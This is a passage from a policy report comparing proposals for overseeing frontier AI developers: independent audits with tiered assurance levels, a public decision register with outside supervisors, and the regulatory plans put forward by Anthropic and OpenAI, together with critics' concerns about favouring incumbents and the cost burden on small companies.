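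This system would help show risks building up across the industry, as bank regulators try to do in banking, but it has not been tested empirically. Mehta proposes exercises in which one team attacks and another responds, and warns that the scores could give false assurance because nobody can audit an ability the way they audit a balance sheet.

### Independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts check developers' safety claims using confidential information. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions and uses models internally. They would also review major changes such as new releases, and their conclusions would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held. A bank could then avoid relying on a report about a model the developer had since changed.

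The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and would be the starting point for all frontier developers. The second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, would give auditors more confidential information and make them less dependent on the company's own statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

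Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient one. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Evidence from a review of current AI assessments and from industries such as accounting and product testing shows that companies can share secrets with outsiders under strict terms, but it doesn't measure how many AI accidents audits would prevent.

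The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction. So an auditor could verify that a model's cyber filter worked without checking how many banks relied on the same at-risk software. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack expertise bring in people who have it, so a payments specialist could join the team.

### A public register of decisions

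Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with a decision record that one company could keep on its own. Before each important decision, the company would write down who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who made the decision, and whether anyone could still reverse it. It would add the outcome later. An outside supervisor would eventually read the full record, and the public would see a summary without the objectors' names.

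Suppose a payments engineer warns that 200 banks can't install a fix before the planned launch, and an executive launches anyway. Under this proposal, the public summary would include the executive's name and the fact that someone had objected, and the supervisor could read the executive's reasons. The engineer would have no power to stop the launch, but the executive could not later claim that nobody had raised the problem.

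The company would also publish how long it took to build each model and how long an independent team took to check it. It would state in advance which checks it had to finish before the next step. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. Anyone deciding on a release during those two months would have lacked an important fact. A widening gap between building time and checking time would show that reviewers were falling behind, although a short review doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

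In a second stage, the company would sign a contract that let a supervisor stop certain actions, including the release of a model above a stated level of ability. All participating companies would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no company paid its own supervisor directly. Legislation would come last. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervision in New York began similarly, when the banks' clearing house examined its own members and suspended those that failed.

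In a comparison of fifty older safeguards, from referees to stock-exchange trading halts, almost all began as one rule that one party adopted. This supports starting small, but the comparison covers safeguards that people still remember, so it may leave out many that began small and disappeared. Credit Suisse shows that formal powers are not enough. The Swiss supervisor had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

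### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that transparency rules were not enough, though they had seemed to be all that was possible. In September he proposed a three-step plan: companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of AI, and the United States would work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed.

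In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and measures to slow the frontier as a whole. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reported that Anthropic was already running a 14-day version of the speed limit. Amodei's essay also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed some training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (Faridi, 2026) reported that OpenAI also called for structured limits on frontier models.

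Amodei's five elements deal mainly with the developer and the model. A risk assessment could cover the effects on payments or hospitals, but none of the five requires consulting the people who run them. Altman said the government was right to decide who saw what and when on cryptography, because code-breaking was a "huge national security issue". That would give security agencies a say over one kind of danger but give financial supervisors no new role.

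Critics suspect that such rules would favor the companies proposing them. *AI Has a Frankenstein Dilemma* (Webster, 2026) asked why the developers' September plan benefited the frontrunners, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for the November proposals. A speed limit could preserve the current ranking by making it harder for others to catch up. Fixed costs also weigh more on small companies. A $20 million audit would cost a developer with $10 billion in revenue 0.2% of that revenue, but would cost one with $100 million 20%.

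Amodei argues that a leading company can raise standards across the industry, because recruits and customers then expect its rivals to match them, but he concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. A rule that benefits Anthropic can still benefit banks. A fairly simple answer to the cost problem is to apply the heaviest duties only to the largest developers, as Mehta proposes and the FRONTIER Act would do. The suspicion of self-interest would be easier to dismiss if the leading companies gave outsiders the power to block a launch. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI company that had said who outside the company could stop anything.
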